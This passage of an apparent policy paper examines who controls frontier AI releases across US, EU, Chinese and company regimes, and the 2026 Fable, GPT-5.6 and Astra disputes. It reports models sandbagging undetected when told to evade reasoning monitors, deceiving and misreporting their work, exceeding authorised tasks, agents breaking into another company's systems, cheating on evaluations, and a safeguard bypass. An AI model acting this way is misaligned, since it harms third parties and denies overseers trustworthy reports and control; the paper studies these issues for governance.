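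Executive Order 14409 did little to strengthen the center's position. In section 3, the only role for NIST, the center's parent body, is as a channel for the Commerce Secretary's advice, while the NSA director makes the designation. The United States thus has two voluntary arrangements for government access to developers' unreleased models, one run by a civilian standards body and the other led by an intelligence agency. The order does not explain how their findings should be combined.

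### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with the president. In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

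The auditor assesses whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", not whether a model is safe enough to release. The accord leaves the developer to set the safety standard and judge whether a model meets it. Suppose a developer decides that its model may answer detailed questions about virology and builds a filter that blocks only the most explicit requests. If the filter works as designed, the company passes the audit, even if most virologists think the design is reckless.

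The accord also creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies will meet to agree on standards and best practices. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but are not among the five developers that CAISI tests. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law as the technology develops.

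After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced dates for these promises. The companies would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim to" meet by the later date to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House described the auditors' job as monitoring "model safety", which is broader than the accord's wording. How useful the audits are will depend largely on whether the contracts with auditors follow the White House's description or the accord.

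Officials have been stricter about security incidents. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, told AI companies that disclosing and repairing security incidents was a national security obligation and no longer voluntary. Its statement specified no penalty, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, described the government as a "cop on the beat" that should not hold companies back, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force has until early February 2027 to recommend how to oversee AI.

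Incident reports could help officials decide when to seek a halt after a model's release, but they do not give officials the decision to release it. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the joint guidance that the NSA, CAISI and CISA issued on 16 October also leaves that decision to each company's leadership.

### State laws

American states have gone further than the federal government by making companies' duties binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first of these state laws. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes the act as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

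SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

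The law lets large developers set their own safety standards but makes those standards enforceable. A large developer that violates its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general may seek in court. The developer may revise the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it. The threat of a penalty discourages companies from quietly ignoring their frameworks under commercial pressure, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

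New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is structured like California's law but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting safety incidents. The text that the legislature first passed would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have written a safety standard into law, though a loosely worded one, but the version agreed with the governor left it out. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law, and Ziosi traces this group of laws to California's example. California legislators also considered private certifiers in SB 813 and the registration of AI auditors in AB 1405.

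These laws may not last in their present form. According to Ropes & Gray, a presidential order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a single national standard. Such a standard could require more of developers than state laws do, or replace those laws' requirements with weaker ones. The Congressional Research Service cites one federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

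### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority far more power over frontier models than any American law or agreement does. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

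Even so, the Commission does not license models. A provider that believes it has met its duties may launch without waiting for the Commission to respond. The Commission's AI Office can ask for documents at any time. If the documents are not enough to show whether the provider is complying, or if an official panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, the office may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by deeper technical means, including access to source code.

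If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can contest the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel or change it. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model resembles Aghion and Tirole's rule of acting first and facing reversal later. It has the same weakness, because a release is hard to reverse once the provider has published the weights.

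The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the act. A company that declines to sign must satisfy the act by other means. Signatories write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, and release a model only if they judge that it meets those criteria. They send the AI Office a report on each model by the time of its launch, although the full version may follow shortly afterwards if an interim report arrives on time.

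The code also asks signatories to bring in independent external evaluators before launch, with two exceptions. A provider can go without them if the model is about as safe as another whose safety the provider has already established, or if the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A provider that relies on either exception must explain why in its report. The exceptions are sensible while good evaluators are scarce, but the provider is the first to judge whether they apply. It also chooses the evaluators and can release the model despite their objections, though the Commission may read those objections and act on them.

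The EU's arrangement counts as regulated, in the sense used so far, only after a model launches, when the Commission's findings can be binding. Evaluation before launch is advisory. Much of the burden therefore falls on officials, who have to notice a problem and support it with evidence while the model is already in use.

### Britain and China

Britain has no law of this kind, and UK AISI still depends on developers' consent. The government promised in 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but its September 2026 AI update listed no such bill. UK AISI and CAISI have almost the same formal authority over a release.

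China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under article 17, providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the authorities before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots.

The filing described in the Chinese text works more like prior approval than notification. The provider submits its assessment to a local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can test the service and ask for changes before the national administration completes the registration. Providers ordinarily wait for that registration before opening the service to the public. The state sets the standard, reviews the evidence and can delay a launch, but the provider does much of the testing itself or hires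 someone to do it.

China's requirements, however, mainly address other risks: political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. The accompanying national standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. That pass rate may be tolerable for rude or politically awkward answers, but it would be hard to justify for instructions on making a pathogen. The measures also exempt research and internal uses that do not serve the public in mainland China. China's experience is good evidence that a government can run prior approval for a large number of AI services, but much weaker evidence about whether officials could judge the dangerous capabilities of a frontier model.

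### Company policies

The developers' own policies supply most of the detail that the laws omit. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and made more of its own actions depend on what its competitors do. It also introduced regular Risk Reports, in which it explains the dangers its models pose and why it considers those dangers acceptable.

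The policy gives authority to Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, provide oversight. The policy also provides for outside experts to review some Risk Reports with few redactions. A harsh review could embarrass the company, but the reviewers cannot stop a release.

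Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership may accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision. This is close to the separation Fama and Jensen described between staff who propose and directors who can refuse. Most of the directors are not employees, but they act for OpenAI, not the public. The framework also permits OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

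The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case before external launch, and an internal governance body decides whether the case is adequate. The company intends to inform the authorities if a model reaches such a level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but the authorities would need a separate legal basis to act.

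None of the three policies lets an outsider overrule the company. The accord's external auditors will not change this, because they report to a board committee. The strongest outside constraint on the policies is the law. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework, and the European Commission can reject a provider's reasoning about its risks, but both act after the company has made its release decision.

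### Rights on paper and in practice

These laws, agreements and policies establish who has formal authority, but they are poor evidence of who would prevail in a dispute. The European Commission has the power to restrict a model, but we can't tell from the statute whether officials would use it once thousands of European businesses depended on that model. Executive Order 14409 gives American officials no general veto, but a developer that wants federal contracts or fears export controls may treat a private objection as a veto. Within a company, leaders might always follow an advisory safety group's recommendations or always reject them under the same rules.

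The table shows who holds each right under the laws, agreements and company policies. "Developer" includes the company's board. The entries for halting exclude general powers under other laws.

| Regime | Setting the bar | Testing | Interpreting | Deciding | Publishing | Halting later | Appointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director, for cyber designation only | Federal agencies, if the developer gives access | NSA director, on designation only | Developer; officials help choose early partners | No duty in the order | Developer | The order names the agencies |
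| CAISI agreements | No common bar | CAISI, alongside the developer | Each for itself | Developer | No public transparency in the 2024 agreements | Developer | Government funds CAISI; developer agrees to admit it |
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer and its auditor | Auditor, on controls; developer, on safety | Developer | Reports go to the developer's board | Developer | Developer |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developer, in a published framework | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, under a legal duty | Developer; the state can seek penalties | Developer |
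| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer under the code; Commission can challenge | Developer and external evaluators; Commission can run its own tests | Developer first, then Commission | Developer | Developer; full reports go to the AI Office | Commission or developer | Developer; Commission for its own tests |
| United Kingdom | No statutory bar | UK AISI by agreement, alongside the developer | Each for itself | Developer | No statutory duty | Developer | Government funds UK AISI; developer agrees to admit it |
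| China, for public services | State | Provider or its contractor; officials can also test | Cyberspace Administration | Provider, after registration | Cyberspace Administration lists registered services | Cyberspace Administration or provider | Provider chooses any contractor |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies | Developer | Developer, with some outside testers | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

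## What happened in the disputed releases of 2026

American developers formally have the right to decide when to release a model. But in June 2026 the government caused Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a third. Both companies also held models back on their own, Anthropic in April and OpenAI in September. Officials said little in public, so much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies' statements or from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

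### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic warned that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in critical software, according to a later Bloomberg Government article, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In April the company shared the model with selected partners but did not release it to the public, The Information reported.

Anthropic set the safety standard, did most of the testing and made the decision. METR and Epoch AI tested the model only briefly before launch. No law required Anthropic to restrict the release, and the restriction appears to have been its own idea. The company judged the model acceptable for some users and too dangerous for the rest, a distinction that a simple certificate of safety could not have recorded.

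About two months later, Anthropic was ready to sell a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards. In the month before that launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This looks like the initiative Aghion and Tirole expect from an agent with the final say, since a company that holds back its best model has a strong reason to find a safe way to sell it. Anthropic may also have had other reasons for restraint. A limited release needs less computing capacity and advertises the model's power to large organisations that can pay well for it.

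### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, with safeguards that redirect certain requests, including some about cybersecurity and biology, to an older model. It released Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. Anthropic concluded that Fable's remaining risk was comparable to that of models already on the market, and the government did not prevent the release.

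At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that placed both models under export controls. It barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

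Export controls are an odd way to enforce a safety standard. An American criminal could misuse Fable as easily as a foreign one, yet the order did not forbid Americans to use it. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users, and a developer that already checked nationality might have kept serving them. Export controls make more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign governments. The broadcaster DW linked their concern to the possibility that foreign militaries or intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could exploit the flaws such models find.

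The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic later said that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic complied but objected to the evidence and the procedure. It argued that the bypass was narrow and gave access only to routine defensive work. In its own tests, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it listed, including its small Haiku 4.5 and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards that withstand every attempt, so withdrawing models over flaws like this one would stop nearly all new releases. On procedure, it complained that the government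 had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

The disagreement depends on which safety standard Fable had to meet. Its safeguards let through some requests that Anthropic designed them to refuse, but Anthropic's comparison with other models suggests that Fable gave attackers nothing new. Both can be true because Anthropic had set the filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so someone could get past them without reaching anything dangerous. Whether a model gives attackers anything new seems the better standard for deciding whether to withdraw it, since that standard concerns harm. But Anthropic chose the models for the comparison and ran the tests itself, and officials may have had evidence that they did not share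 with the company.

Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, so developers and governments had no common standard for when to act. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the draft, a jailbreak is more serious if it takes attackers further beyond existing tools, works for more kinds of attack, needs less effort to turn into an attack, and is easier for others to discover. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right. The drafters all have a commercial interest in a lenient scale, although Amazon employs the researchers who found the bypass.

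Negotiations lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first but only for selected American users, which again suggests that officials cared a great deal about who had access.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter with the government's help. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests during ordinary programming more often. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought so of the old safeguards too, the order is unlikely to have reflected CAISI's technical judgement. However, this account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which had an interest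 in presenting it favourably.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different account of the negotiations. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Alignment with American interests could cover much more than safety.

When the models returned, Anthropic made several commitments to the government, none of which gives officials a veto. It promised them expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its staff would work alongside government evaluators, and it would report serious jailbreaks quickly and supply computing power for official tests. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Anthropic described some of this as a continuation of earlier work and did not present any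 of it as a condition for lifting the order.

### GPT-5.6

While the controls on Fable were still in force, OpenAI received a request from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They wanted the company to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few partners that the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios, which relied on one unnamed source, called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict access, according to a Politico report relayed in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*.

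The preview began on 26 June. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20 partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was limiting access at the government's request and had told officials which partners were participating. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put it more strongly in a memo to staff, writing that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

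Telling the government who the customers are is very different from needing its approval for each one. Government records tend to support Altman's version. The earliest clearance message in the index that Bot Mutiny summarised is dated 25 June, the day of Altman's memo. Some of the messages may concern other companies' models, but they show that officials were clearing customers at the time.

It is harder to establish whether OpenAI could have refused. A source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* claimed that Washington had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But it also said that such a process should not become the long-term default, complaining that it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.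 OpenAI said it had agreed because this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

OpenAI's own safety standard did not require the delay. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks, one level below Critical. In tests on two web browsers, Sol, the flagship version, found bugs and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient for that level of risk. It also argued that broad access would help defenders, because the models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

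CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch. A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Later reports of an official approval, such as Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, repeat the Axios source's claim without independent confirmation.

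Both accounts can be accurate. Executive Order 14409 created no power to grant permission, so the official was right about the law, and OpenAI may still have waited until officials were satisfied. The models went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The White House's statement does not indicate what CAISI found or whether the tests led to any changes, so it is hard to tell whether those 13 days made the release safer.

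### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached Critical, the company's highest threshold for cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company said it was expanding its tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

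OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. GPT-5.6 had not managed a complete attack on a browser, so the threshold separated the two models.

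OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September even though the model had crossed the threshold, because it judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It initially reserved the most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI's safety results for Astra were mixed. On the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which left the remaining 8.5% to filters and account monitoring. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When instructed to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI had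 not found the model doing this unprompted and considered it better aligned overall, but the finding makes any certificate based on test scores less reliable, whoever issues it.

The US government's role is unclear, because neither of OpenAI's two September statements mentions an American government review. The voluntary framework for reviewing covered models had existed since the end of July, and a model with Critical cyber capabilities was an obvious candidate. UK AISI did test Astra before its release, and found that it attacked simulated targets outside its instructions more often than earlier models did, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Astra was more likely to respect such limits. OpenAI had the right to interpret the evidence and make the decision, so it did not have to resolve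 the disagreement before launch.

The work on Astra also showed a limit of any rule that applies only at release, which would give a certifier no say over what happens during development. OpenAI distinguished between people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions on its own, and noted that the second danger also exists during development. In July its agents had broken into another company's systems during a cyber test. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and delayed a larger training run until 28 August.

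### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately report what it had done, and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

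OpenAI set that bar, ran the tests and made the decision. The public can't tell how far short the model fell. It did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, but the original Wall Street Journal report did not name the evaluations.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Users would have welcomed this, but the same persistence could lead it to use outside tools without permission, even when doing so might be unsafe. Jain said persistence and obedience were difficult to balance. A government evaluator would face the same difficulty, because a stricter limit on what the model may do also makes it less useful.

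OpenAI cancelled this version but intended to keep using the same base model and to train later versions to behave better, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company's *Deployment safety* page has since listed a system card for a sister model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and OpenAI went on to release its GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI lost one product launch, which is a real loss but much smaller than giving up a generation of models.

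### Authority without a licensing law

The table sets the cases side by side, with the launch and withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as separate decisions.

| Decision | Who set the bar | Who tested | Who decided | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview limited, April | Anthropic | Anthropic; METR and Epoch AI briefly | Anthropic | The model could find and exploit flaws in critical software |
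| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, 9 June | Anthropic | Anthropic, US government, UK AISI, private testers | Anthropic | Safeguards kept Fable's risk close to that of existing models |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn, 12 June | Government, without giving Anthropic specifics | Amazon's researchers beforehand; CAISI and Anthropic afterwards | Commerce Department for foreign nationals; Anthropic for everyone else | National security |
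| GPT-5.6 limited, then launched, June and July | OpenAI; the government's bar is unknown | OpenAI, outside testers, CAISI | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Security concerns; OpenAI later cited its safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra launched in stages, September | OpenAI | OpenAI, UK AISI | OpenAI | Safeguards sufficient for a Critical model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled, September | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Deception and exceeding authorised tasks |

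In June the US government had authority in practice over two releases, even though there was no licensing law. It halted Fable using formal powers that Congress had granted for another purpose. No one has identified a formal power it had over the release of GPT-5.6, yet that model reached the public later than OpenAI had wanted.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority comes from knowing more than the other party. Officials almost certainly knew less about GPT-5.6 than OpenAI did, so their influence more likely came from what they could do to a company that refused. OpenAI had seen them do it to Anthropic two weeks earlier. A government can therefore delay a release without being able to judge it well.

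The clear advantage of acting this way is speed. The Commerce Department reached Anthropic three days after the launch, while a regulator with hearings and notice periods might have taken months. But Anthropic received no specific reasons, and neither it nor OpenAI had a published standard to consult beforehand. Officials could also avoid responsibility for the outcome. If GPT-5.6 had caused a disaster, the White House could have pointed to its statement that the decision rested with OpenAI.

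The cases are also evidence that developers sometimes put safety ahead of a launch. Mythos Preview is the stronger example, because cyberattacks mostly hurt people who are not Anthropic's customers. GPT-6.1 exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, faults that would have hurt OpenAI's own customers first. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* predicts that developers will invest in preventing harm to their customers, so the cancellation is weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a profitable model that endangered only outsiders.

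### Other explanations

Anthropic was in a separate dispute with the administration over the limits it placed on military use of its models, and officials may have used Amazon's report as an excuse to punish the company. Several facts fit this explanation: the letter was vague, Anthropic received a binding order while OpenAI received a request, and the government took no action against other models that, according to Anthropic, could do the same things.

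Other facts fit this explanation poorly. OpenAI was not a party to that dispute, but within two weeks the White House had asked it to restrict a model over similar concerns. The government also lifted the controls on Fable in under three weeks, after a technical change addressed the reported bypass. A simpler reason for the difference in treatment is that Fable was already on sale when officials learned of the problem, so they needed a way to stop its use at once, while GPT-5.6 had not launched and a request was enough. The dispute may have made officials more willing to issue an order, but it cannot explain both interventions.

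OpenAI probably cooperated partly because it wanted to influence the framework that the administration was still designing in June. It wrote that it was working with officials towards a repeatable process for future releases. But if Politico's report is correct, the government still influenced the decision, because OpenAI would not otherwise have limited the release.

June may also have been exceptional. Officials had a new executive order but no finished procedure, so they improvised. By September they had a framework, and Astra launched without a public dispute even though it was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 by OpenAI's own measure. The government may have stepped back, or its influence may have become routine and harder to see. The messages clearing early partners continued until 17 September, which suggests the second.

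Five cases are enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. One withdrawal under export controls shows that the US government can halt a model without a licensing law. Anthropic and a US official both confirmed the withdrawal, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on an unnamed source. The evidence that OpenAI needed approval for GPT-5.6 is weaker. It consists of a leaked memo, an anonymous source and an index of withheld records, and the White House denies the claim.

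The cases cannot show how often either side makes the right decision, because they became public through company announcements or leaks. A developer that overruled its own safety staff and launched quietly might leave no trace. It is also unclear which of these decisions were mistakes. If Anthropic's comparison of models was sound, the Fable order was a wrongful hold that cut off hundreds of millions of people for nearly three weeks. If officials knew of a more serious bypass, the order may have prevented a wrongful clearance from doing harm.

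## What testing can establish, and with what access

Whether the Fable order was a mistake depends on what attackers could have done with the model. Tests can only partly establish this, and they are more conclusive when a model does something dangerous than when it doesn't. These limits apply to both developers and outside evaluators.

### Finding a danger and ruling one out

If a model breaks into a test network, the evaluator knows it has that ability. But a failure doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because the evaluator may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full abilities, and if they do it badly, a dangerous model can look harmless.

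Chance can also hide an ability. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack on each attempt. Ten attempts then have a 35% chance of producing no success, and the evaluator might conclude that the model can't do it. An attacker who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. More attempts reduce this problem, but they don't help if every attempt uses the same inadequate method.

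Some models also notice when they are being tested. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research on OpenAI's o3, which mentioned being evaluated in 2% of cases at the start of one stretch of training and in more than 20% by the end. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, that is poor evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. The paper also describes Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model that sought reward instead of doing its tasks as intended. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in it, yet it was strongly inclined to join in a simulation of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

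Finally, a test may be too easy. If a model completes every task, the evaluator knows that the model is at least that capable but cannot tell how much more it can do.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own. It used the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, length here means the time a skilled person would need, so the measure does not indicate how long the model itself can keep running.

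Sol cheated in these tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task forbade, and sometimes obtained information about the expected answers. METR's result depended on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
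| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. At 11.3 hours, Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

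How to score cheating on a test depends on the danger being assessed. Counting the attempt as a failure makes sense when the worry is automated research, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do a long piece of research properly. But if the worry is that a model could get around restrictions, the same attempt is evidence that it can. An agreed safety bar would have to specify which danger the test is meant to assess before anyone ran it.

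METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI made the stronger claim that Sol did not even reach High. Both conclusions may well be correct, but METR's was a weaker second check than an independent measurement would have been, because it relied partly on OpenAI's figures and an error in them could mislead both organizations. METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

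### A simulated network attack

UK AISI has measured cyber abilities more directly. Many cyber tests use short puzzles that each exercise one skill. Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. A real attacker has to combine many such skills, so UK AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

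Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. About a month after Mythos launched, the institute tested a newer checkpoint, or snapshot, of the model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

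Ten attempts are too few to establish that the newer checkpoint was better at this task. If both checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The results from a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", are better evidence that the model had improved. The newer checkpoint completed this simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that no earlier model had passed it, including the previous version of Mythos.

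A certificate based on the April tests would therefore have been out of date by May, even though the model's name was the same. A certifier would need a rule for when a change to a model requires a new test. That rule is hard to write because developers change their models often and most changes make little difference.

The April result was also a minimum estimate of the model's ability. The institute limited the model to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and its performance was still improving when it reached that limit, according to The Decoder. A well-funded attacker could use more tokens. Now that one model has finished both simulations, the institute needs harder ones to tell the next few models apart.

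These results are strong evidence that Mythos could carry out a long attack in a simulation, but weaker evidence that it could do the same to a company whose security staff watch for intruders and can respond.

### The model tested and the model sold

Before Astra's release, UK AISI tested a version without OpenAI's cyber classifiers and found that it went beyond its instructions more often than earlier models. The finding is therefore about a version that ordinary customers could not buy.

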